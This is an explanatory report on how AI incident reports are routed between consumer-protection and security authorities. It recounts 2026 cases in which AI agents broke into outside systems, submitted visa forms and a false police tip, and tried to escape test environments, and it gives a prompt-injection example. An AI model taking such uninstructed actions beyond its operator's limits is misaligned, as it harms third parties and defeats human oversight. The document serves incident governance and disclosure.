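# How AI incidents are routed between consumer protection and national security authorities

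## What is an AI incident, and who can receive a report of one?

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body that an artificial intelligence system has caused harm or come close to it. That body may be a consumer protection agency, a product-safety regulator, a computer emergency response team, an intelligence or law enforcement agency, or a public database that volunteers help to run. These bodies differ in their powers and in how much they keep secret, so the choice among them largely determines who investigates, who is warned, what the public learns, and whether an injured person can get redress.

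In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at a building near the Pentagon spread across social media. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how a financial news site reported the image and the US stock market dipped briefly before experts exposed the fake. Several authorities could plausibly have taken a report of the incident. A securities regulator would look for anyone who had traded on the fall. A consumer protection agency would ask the company behind the image generator whether it had promised safeguards that its product lacked. An intelligence agency would want to know whether a foreign government had planted the image and whether more were coming, and would probably not share its findings. A computer emergency response team would check for a hacked account or machine and, if it found none, close the case. Volunteers submitted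 the episode to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of mostly press reports, but its editors have no power to investigate.

### Incidents, hazards and near-misses

A common starting point for definitions is the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

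- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the harm has not yet happened but plausibly could. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with weaknesses in a system's design, training or operating context that might eventually cause harm.

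The OECD definition is broader than it looks, because "health" includes mental health, "use" includes deliberate misuse, and "property" includes financial loss and damage to an organization's reputation. The Pentagon image qualifies even though the image generator presumably worked as its makers intended. Lee Dixon and Frase use a narrower definition, which requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behavior. The OECD's broader definition is useful for counting harms, but it covers a user's psychological crisis as well as a power grid failure, and few existing authorities are equipped to deal with both.

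Perset and Aranda also distinguish serious AI incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Someone therefore has to be able to track the smaller incidents together. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the OECD's two main definitions and proposes a standard set of 29 criteria for describing an event, but leaves each country free to decide how to respond.

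US agencies have defined the near-miss more narrowly in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence" has been the US administration's official name for AI since September 2026.) The guidance concerns control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It is therefore always an event, unlike a hazard, which can be a standing condition. A near-miss also has no victim, so the company running the system may be the only party able to report it, and a regulator that relies on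 complaints from the public will seldom hear of one.

### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

Who can report an incident depends on who was involved. The developer builds or trains the AI system, the deployer uses it in a service or organization, and the user interacts with it. An affected third party, such as an investor who sold shares because of the Pentagon image, suffers the consequences without having chosen to use the system.

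One company can hold more than one of these roles, but different parties often hold them. Lee Dixon and Frase give the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States offered for healthy eating tips. The association took it down after it reportedly gave advice that could harm people seeking help. The association was the deployer, the chatbot's designers were the developers, and the people seeking help were the users.

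Developers, deployers, users and third parties each see a different part of the event. A developer usually holds the technical records, a deployer knows the setting, and a user knows what the system did at the time. A third party may not know that AI was involved. This affects the kind of report each can make. Lee Dixon and Frase distinguish mandatory reporting by organizations under a legal duty, voluntary reporting under guidelines, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. A developer under a legal duty will report to the agency the law names, while a user is more likely to complain to a consumer agency, the company or a newspaper.

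The same event can also look different from two of these positions. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to. NIST, NSA and CISA note that one event can be both a control incident, whose source is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or its information. The agent's operator and the company it broke into could each file an accurate report, in different terms and with different agencies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify.

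### Two families of authority

The authorities that might take such reports fall into two broad groups, which differ mainly in what they do with the reports.

Consumer protection and product-safety bodies look at the company and its product. In the United States they include the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the road-safety regulator and the state attorneys general. Depending on its legal powers, such a body can order or negotiate a recall, seek a fine, or press for refunds and other redress. Lee Dixon and Frase cite the road-safety regulator's investigation of crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, with more than 736 crashes reported by 2023. Much of this work has to be public, because a recall achieves little if owners never hear of it. The OECD runs a global portal of government product recalls.

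Security bodies defend systems, warn those who may be hit next, and try to identify and stop whoever is responsible. CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency, is one example. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agency rewrote its online form so that organizations describe attacks in consistent terms, some taken from a standard catalog of attacker techniques. Analysts can then compare reports, link attacks on separate organizations to one campaign, and warn other potential targets. Federal civilian agencies must follow reporting rules, but CISA only encourages critical infrastructure operators and other organizations to report.

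Security bodies have reason to restrict what they circulate, because victims who report voluntarily expect discretion and attackers can learn what defenders know from a detailed bulletin. Their documents often carry a label showing how widely recipients may share the contents. The joint guidance on AI agents has the most permissive label, "TLP:CLEAR". According to War on the Rocks' *Data Incoming*, the US government routinely collects and releases safety data about aircraft, highways, hospitals and workplaces, but not about cybersecurity.

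The contrast is one of degree, since consumer agencies keep some investigations confidential and security agencies publish many warnings. Still, the two kinds of agency need different things from a report, as older rules on data breaches illustrate. The Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC* contrasts US state laws, which aim to tell consumers about a breach so that they can guard against identity theft, with most federal requirements, which inform regulators so that they can manage risk. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey 2026) argues that governments should first settle which decisions a report is meant to drive, because those decisions determine the deadline and the questions on the form. An agency that warns other targets needs technical details within hours or days. An agency that orders refunds needs to establish who bought what and what the seller promised, and it can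 usually wait for a fuller account.

### What a CERT does with a report

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs), also called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), do not fit neatly into either family. The *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019) from FIRST, the international association of such teams, describes a CSIRT as a unit that helps a defined "constituency" prevent, detect and handle computer security incidents. The constituency might be one company, a research network or a whole country. National teams often coordinate the others, and some offer limited services to all citizens.

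ENISA's *Good Practice Guide for Incident Management*, an older manual from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lays out the procedure:

1. **Receipt and registration.** A report arrives, most often by email. The team gives it a reference number and links it to any related report.
2. **Verification.** Staff check whether the report describes a real IT security incident and whether it concerns their own constituency. If it belongs to someone else's, they forward it to the responsible CERT where they know of one. Otherwise they may decline it.
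3. **Classification and assignment.** They make a provisional judgment of the type and severity of the incident, set its priority and choose a handler.
4. **Resolution.** The handler notifies the parties involved, starting with those likely to be worst affected, and collects data from them. The team then analyzes the data, looks for a remedy, proposes and carries out action, and helps remove the cause and restore the systems. It may have to go round this cycle several times.

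ENISA calls the second and third steps triage, a French medical term for deciding whom to treat first when resources are short. Priority can depend on who was attacked as well as how severe the attack is. In one ENISA example, a team protects government websites and also has paying customers in finance. A severe attack on either gets top priority, but the same attack on anyone else gets second priority at best. ENISA also advises teams to ignore reports from anonymous or unreliable sources. This saves effort, but it would shut out an employee who wanted to report an AI company's mistake anonymously.

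A CERT resembles a consumer body in that it helps victims and issues warnings about faulty products, but its incident handling doesn't involve recalls, fines or compensation. FIRST notes that CSIRTs almost always base their warnings about software flaws on information from the vendors' own product security teams. A CERT resembles a security agency in its technical work and its discretion, but its main job is to get systems running safely again, and catching the attacker is usually a matter for the police or other agencies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the difference between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies as a design question. A CERT without enforcement powers belongs with the non-regulatory agencies. Companies may be more candid with it as a result,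 but it can do little for someone harmed by a chatbot.

### How scattered the receiving end is

Nobody has a complete list of the places that might hold a report about AI. McGregor attempted a rough count at a May 2026 workshop that NIST convened to explore definitions and find gaps in existing guidance. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) groups the organizations that run or feed relevant databases. The number in the title comes from the collection of the AI Incident Database, which McGregor directs.

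| Kind of organization | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 23 |
| Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which an industry's members exchange threat information | 19 |
| Threat intelligence | 16 |
| Online and child safety | 9 |
| AI and algorithmic incidents | 7 |
| Digital rights | 7 |
| Commercial risk aggregators | 7 |
| Breach tracking | 6 |
| Vulnerability databases | 5 |
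| Standards bodies not counted elsewhere | 5 |
| Consumer product safety | 4 |

These figures add up to about 108, and McGregor left the list open. The list is one expert's estimate, and it mixes government offices with charities and private firms, so it is a poor guide to who has the power to act. The proportions are still suggestive, with about 46 entries for sharing centers, threat intelligence, breach tracking and vulnerability databases, and four for consumer product safety.

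Many of these organizations do not take incident reports in the strict sense. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for a formal notice to a designated authority within a set period after the event, and "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The Forum does information sharing and takes no part in mandatory reporting. A developer could therefore tell its peers about a problem without any regulator learning of it.

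Official channels are fragmented too. Healey cites a federal government finding that 22 US agencies had cyber incident reporting requirements and only three of them accepted another agency's form.

### Two ways to sort a report wrongly

An AI incident report can go to so many places that someone has to decide where each one belongs, whether a company lawyer choosing whom to notify or an official receiving the report. That person can make two basic errors.

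One way to misroute a report is to send a consumer matter into the security channel. Had someone reported Tessa's eating advice to a CERT, staff following ENISA's questions would have found no intrusion and no stolen data, and could properly have rejected the report. ENISA's workflow includes a branch for forwarding a case to another CERT but none for passing it to a product regulator, so the report could go no further even though everyone had followed the procedure. If a security agency did accept the report, it might restrict the details. Users would then keep using the product without a warning, and the consumer regulator would have one fewer complaint to count.

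The opposite error is to send a security matter into the consumer channel. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman caught in a scam that used Brad Pitt's name. A consumer agency might log such a case as a single fraud complaint. If an organized group were running the same scheme against many people, investigators who compared technical traces across reports would be more likely to notice and to warn others in time. Delay could do more harm when the target is an AI system itself, because the attacker may move on to other targets while a case officer is still writing to the company.

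The second error is probably noticed more often, since an attack that spreads is easier to detect than a consumer complaint lost in a restricted file. McGregor argues that records of accidents and malfunctions are politically difficult to collect because they bear on product liability, whereas companies already collaborate on security. A developer that could honestly describe an event either way may therefore have an incentive to call it a security matter.

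Government guidance could have the same emphasis. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents NIST's plan for separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction, and its examples include chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. It proposes that this work cover harm "particularly to national security and public safety".

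## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026, and when?

Between May and August 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems or submitted forms to live government websites without being instructed to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or running code, with little supervision. Five of these cases are documented well enough to trace the report from the company to its recipient. All five happened during training or testing, so there was no customer to complain. Only the developer, a testing contractor or a victim who noticed could report the incidents, and in practice the developer usually chose whom to tell and when.

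### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents working together to score better on a cybersecurity test hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers this the most severe incident the company has seen. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), the agents also compromised accounts at several other services, so those services had reason to want a warning too.

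OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate. METR published its findings on August 26. OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though it remains unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report.

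Fischer and Presta do not give a date for the report to the AI Office. Like Mills and TechSpot, they also do not say when Hugging Face heard from OpenAI or whether Hugging Face had already noticed the intruders. Outsiders can therefore read much more about what the agents did than about who heard of it first.

### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its older training and evaluation runs and found in mid-August that its models had also entered Australian government websites in June. In the most serious case, an agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18 US time (early on June 19 in eastern Australia). The portal is run by the agency Services Australia. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the agent's task was to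 find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed the breach. A minister tabled the messages in parliament in November after a senator asked for them. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12. The team emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on September 10.

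The choice of address drew almost as much criticism as the delay. Fischer and Presta call it a general public inbox, and Information Age describes it as an address that the agency set up for the public to send cybersecurity tips. OpenAI had therefore reached the right department, but through a channel open to anyone. The message ran to five paragraphs and ended "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

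Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff opened the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing whether the flaw was real on Monday, September 14, and confirmed it on Tuesday. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defense agency, that same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on September 22, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

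The Australian government added its own delay, perhaps partly because of the form of the notice. The email stated that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read internal files, but it arrived as a vulnerability report, and staff handled it as one by checking whether the vulnerability existed. That is a sensible response to a tip from a stranger, but a slow way for a government to learn that a foreign company's AI agent has been inside one of its servers.

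Altman had an easier opportunity to disclose the breach earlier in September, when he met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, but Marles said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at a press conference in New York on September 23, after government staff had worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce it first. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint about the delay.

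OpenAI notified the other Australian agencies on different dates. It told the Victorian health department on September 10, the same day as Services Australia, and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on September 18. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24, some six weeks after its review had found the activity. By about then, the prime minister's announcement was already in the news. The institute's case was milder, since Stanciuc reports that the data the agents downloaded there appears to have been public, but the institute still had reason to want to know that someone had tried to get around its access controls.

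OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving each agency a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On September 28, the company apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing, "We also should have handled our response better." Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. OpenAI also promised a taskforce of outside local experts, which is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases before the end of the year.

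Wanting a complete account was a weak reason to wait in this case, even though an early report can be wrong and cause needless alarm. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it on September 15, more than a month after OpenAI had recorded it, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime. A two-line warning would have been enough to start the repair. Waiting also didn't settle the facts. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reported on September 29 that the model had taken login credentials. Either OpenAI learned more after it wrote the email or one of the two accounts is mistaken.

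### Google's Gemini and three companies

The Google case involved a fourth party, Irregular, which tests AI models for their developers. Irregular was running a hacking exercise in May when Google's Gemini model misidentified real businesses as part of the exercise and entered the protected systems of three of them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on September 18, seven to eight weeks later, and Fischer and Presta note that it did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

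Google told the victims, according to Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes her as saying "we ensured the three entities were made aware". Neither Xinhua nor Sabin gives a date for that notice or mentions a report to any government, though one may have been made. The reported statements do not explain why Google kept quiet in public, but they suggest how it saw the matter: the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, it caused no damage, and Google did not regard its behavior as misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developer did not intend.

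Anthropic's models had been involved in similar breaches during Irregular's tests, and the company published a report on incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations on July 30. The two developers had the same contractor and the same kind of problem, but they disclosed it about seven weeks apart because each company chose when to do so.

Google has not named the three businesses, so outsiders cannot ask them when they heard or what they were told. In Australia a senator could demand the emails, but a private company does not have to release its emails to the public, and it may have reasons to keep a break-in quiet.

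### Anthropic's visa applications and false homicide tip

Anthropic disclosed its two cases together on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application on a live State Department website and submitted that. The department counted one application in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). It processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

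Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on Thursday, October 8, one day before it published. The accounts do not include the date when it discovered them. If Anthropic had known about the first one since the spring, it kept quiet for months while the model sent 19 more. But if a single review in September turned up all 20, the notice was fairly prompt.

The other case is easier to date. On July 18, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic detected the submission in late September (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026) and notified the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say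 website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

The police had not known about the tip. They searched the site's records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a statement, they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The spam label had prevented harm, but if a detective had taken the tip seriously, the police would have needed to hear about it in July.

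Anthropic said it withheld the organizations' names partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that it limited other details for the same reasons. It described the real-world impact as minimal. It also said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. The White House's AI task force responded by declaring such disclosures mandatory. A State Department official and the Philadelphia police nevertheless made the names public.

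### Where the time went

| Case | Event | Developer learned | Victim told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Date not given | Date not given | EU AI Office, date not given | By early August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10, by email to an inbox for public security tips | Same email; Australian Signals Directorate on September 15, from Services Australia | September 23, by the prime minister |
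| Google, three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date not given | Unknown | September 18, after a press query |
| Anthropic, visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Date not given | October 8, State Department | Same notice; White House briefed | October 9, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, homicide tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7, Philadelphia police | Same notice; White House briefed | October 9, by Anthropic and the police |

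The delays are calculated from these dates. Where the record gives only a month or part of one, the delay is a range that covers every possible date.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to victim notice | Event to victim notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Under 6 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days | 97 days |
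| Google, three companies | 7 to 13 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Anthropic, visa form in May | Unknown | Unknown | 130 to 160 days | 131 to 161 days |
| Anthropic, visa forms in August | Unknown | Unknown | 38 to 68 days | 39 to 69 days |
| Anthropic, homicide tip | 65 to 74 days | 7 to 16 days | 81 days | 83 days |

(The Australian government counts 84 days to the Medicare notice, because it starts from the American date of the breach.)

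The total wait was nearly the same in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, but it was divided differently. Anthropic told the police within about two weeks of finding the tip, whereas OpenAI took four weeks to tell Services Australia. In both cases, most of the wait came before the company knew anything. Hoefer counts at least three separate clocks in the Philadelphia episode. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by two weeks at most. To eliminate the other nine or ten weeks, Anthropic would have had to watch its agents more closely while they ran.

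The dates also suggest that companies timed some notices to fit their own schedules. Anthropic contacted the police two days before its report came out and the State Department one day before. OpenAI waited until it thought its investigation was ready. Waiting lets a company tell everyone one consistent story at once, but it doesn't help a recipient who has a server to repair or a false lead to discard.

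The developers generally reported to the victim. In three cases the victim was a public body, so this also meant telling a government, and the news then went mostly to security officials and the offices of political leaders. The EU AI Office is the only regulator known to have received a report directly. No consumer protection agency appears in any of the five accounts. That is not necessarily a failure, because no buyer of a product lost money or came to harm. Mills mentions another OpenAI episode, in which agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Leaving out consumer and privacy regulators would be harder to defend in that case, because the people affected were customers and such a regulator would have had an obvious interest in hearing about it.

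### Tens of thousands of other incidents

The five cases are a tiny part of what the companies are looking into. On September 26 Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some occurred in internal testing and others in the real world, and the total could grow much larger. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the company.

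A large number is unsurprising given how much testing developers do. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and other developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic has published one rate, from an experiment in which escaping the test environment was the only way to solve the task. Its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts. The experiment was designed to provoke the behavior, so the rate in ordinary use may be far lower.

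Few of these events would count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. An escape attempt that the test environment contained might be a near-miss or a test that worked as intended. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the tens of thousands of events fall into each category. In September, according to Fortune, OpenAI chose six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior to disclose.

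This is also why the five cases are weak evidence of how developers usually behave. They became known because a prime minister spoke, a newspaper asked questions or a company decided to publish. If OpenAI or Google had privately warned other victims within a day, or had left others unwarned, the public record would not show it. The known harm was also small in all five cases, so they don't show whether a company would warn victims sooner if lives were at risk. They do show that a well-resourced developer can know about a break-in at a government agency for four weeks before sending an email about it.

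If a government demanded to see every report, its own officials would have to sort through them. An official who spent ten minutes on each of 20,000 reports would need more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work, only to decide which ones deserved a second look. Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security operations center, took five days to confirm the flaw described in a single email.

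## Which facts about an incident decide where it goes?

Officials sorting thousands of reports can't investigate each one before deciding which agency should handle it, so they have to rely on a few basic facts: what part the AI system played, who directed it, who was harmed and how badly, whether a foreign state or critical infrastructure is involved, and whether the details would help an attacker. Most reporting rules use only some of these facts, and different facts can point to different agencies for the same incident.

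A preliminary question is whether AI caused the event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, put this first among eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then tested the criteria on ten incidents. They dropped one, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That did no harm, because the Indian authorities had already disrupted it. A report of a plot still under way would need to reach the police whatever the AI's role.

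### Source, target or tool

A footnote in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. Following existing federal law and guidance, it defines a cybersecurity incident as an event, or the imminent threat of one, that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security rules or acceptable use policies. Control incidents are defined by their source, the AI system, rather than by their target.

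The two overlap in a case like the Medicare portal break-in, but a control incident does not have to involve hacking. The footnote's examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authority.

Raunak and Cihon draw a similar line between AI as the "object" of an incident and AI as its "subject". The first group includes model theft, poisoned training data and malicious inputs. The second is very broad, covering both a chatbot that invents facts and a state actor that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations. It makes sense to treat the use of AI as a tool, as in the hacking case, as a separate category when routing reports, because a developer can fix a malfunction and close an account, but only the police or an intelligence service can pursue the account's users.

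### Who directed the act

For an event to be a control incident, NIST, NSA and CISA require all of the following:

- one or more AI agents took a significant action;
- neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it;
- the action broke through rules, controls or security measures, stated or implied, that the operator had set to limit the task or preserve human oversight.

The event can happen during development, testing or use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the company. An event that could have become a control incident but did not is a near-miss.

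These definitions depend on control, whereas the OECD's depend on harm. If an agent escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it, the escape can be a full control incident, although the OECD would count it as a hazard at most. Two companies reporting accurately could therefore classify the same escape differently, depending on which form they used.

The requirement that nobody directed the action excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Suppose a travel agent's booking assistant forwards a customer's card number after reading an instruction to do so in invisible text on a hotel's web page. The guidance treats this action as "instructed" because someone directed it, even though the operator never asked for it and has plainly lost control of the assistant in the everyday sense. It therefore does not regard the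 injection as the primary cause of a control incident. It treats a model with a deliberately planted backdoor in the same way.

The distinction has a practical purpose. After a prompt injection, defenders need to find the attacker, block the malicious text and warn others who use the same assistant. After an uninstructed act, the developer has to ask why the model did it and why nothing stopped it. Hoefer observes that these very different events can produce similar headlines. The words "primary cause" seem to leave some room for a mixed case, such as an agent that goes well beyond the instructions in the hidden text.

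The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on web pages and perform them. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Nobody told the model to mislead detectives, but sending the tip was one of the tasks it invented under those instructions. The guidance probably covers the case because it includes implied rules, though a lawyer could argue that the tip was not "significant" because it ended up in a spam folder.

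NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, gave a looser definition: significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. Under this definition, the police tip qualifies more easily as unintended, but a contained escape, which the full guidance would cover, may not qualify at all because it has no impact on the outside world. The practices are voluntary, so the discrepancy matters little unless a mandatory rule copies the shorter definition.

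### Who suffered, and what kind of harm

The victim's identity often decides by default where an incident goes, because victims report incidents to the bodies they know. A business with a compromised server calls a CERT or the police, and a government department tells its own security officials. People harmed by an AI system they never chose to use have the least obvious place to report it.

The seriousness of the harm also depends on who the user is. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reinforces delusional thinking, which is more dangerous for a user who already has psychosis. Some developers estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but incident severity scores do not include those assessments.

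Harm can be difficult to classify. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) review the available schemes in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. One sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains, another separates tangible from intangible harm, and a third classifies the technical cause of the failure. The AI Incident Database hosts several of them, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Such differences are more of a problem for a reporting system that sends each category to a different office than for a database, where one entry can carry several labels.

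*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives an example of such a classification, covering 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 (38%) fall under "malicious actors", 314 under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and 112 under privacy and security. Only 42 (under 3%) fall under human-computer interaction, which is probably where a user's unhealthy dependence on a chatbot would go, though the low figure may partly reflect what people notice and report. The categories also mix two criteria, who caused the incident and what happened, so a criminal's use of AI to steal medical records fits both "malicious actors" and "privacy and security".

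### How severity scales work, and where they fail

A severity scale assigns a number to harm so that officials can compare different kinds of cases and deal with the worst first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a typical scale with five levels and examples for ten kinds of harm. The top level starts at $100 billion in financial losses, more than a million deaths, or an infrastructure collapse that leaves several countries without power. The categories include physical harm, financial loss, discrimination and privacy, but not psychological harm.

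Other scales measure different things. The database behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* rates ten types of harm from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level US military safety standard to rate the effect on operations. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process and calls for an immediate halt, while a negligible one hardly affects the work. This scale suits a company checking automated work, but a companion chatbot that kept a distressed teenager talking until four in the morning could rate as negligible because the service was running normally.

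In the framework that Gomez and colleagues tested, an incident goes to international coordination if it scores 4 or 5 out of 5 and needs several countries to contain it. Less severe incidents may produce an alert or be dropped. Of the ten test cases, five were escalated, two produced alerts and three were dropped. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code.

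The scale worked less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak, users of the image generator in Grok, xAI's chatbot, created about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images of people every hour. A single image might score 2 or 3. Another test case was OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of risk for conditions such as psychosis or mania. By the scale's written descriptions, both cases scored 3 in several categories but neither reached 4 in any, and the scale had no rule for adding these scores up. None of its descriptions covered the main harms, which were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity.

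The assessors still escalated both cases under the framework, because a separate criterion let them group related events and judge them together. This safeguard is useful, but it seems to have depended more on the assessors' judgment than on the scale. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might have judged differently. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm.

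This gap could bias the routing of reports. Deaths, financial losses and hours without power are easy to count, and security agencies exist to prevent them. If a scale measures only these harms, an official working down a ranked list will reach a power failure long before a pattern of self-harm among chatbot users, even if the self-harm does more damage in total.

Thresholds can also be too vague or too high. Gomez and colleagues doubt that a developer could quickly test whether an event infringed fundamental rights, as the EU AI Act requires. They also point out that a breach causing psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Its thresholds include disruption to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, effects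 in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000, all of which a bank can check against its own records.

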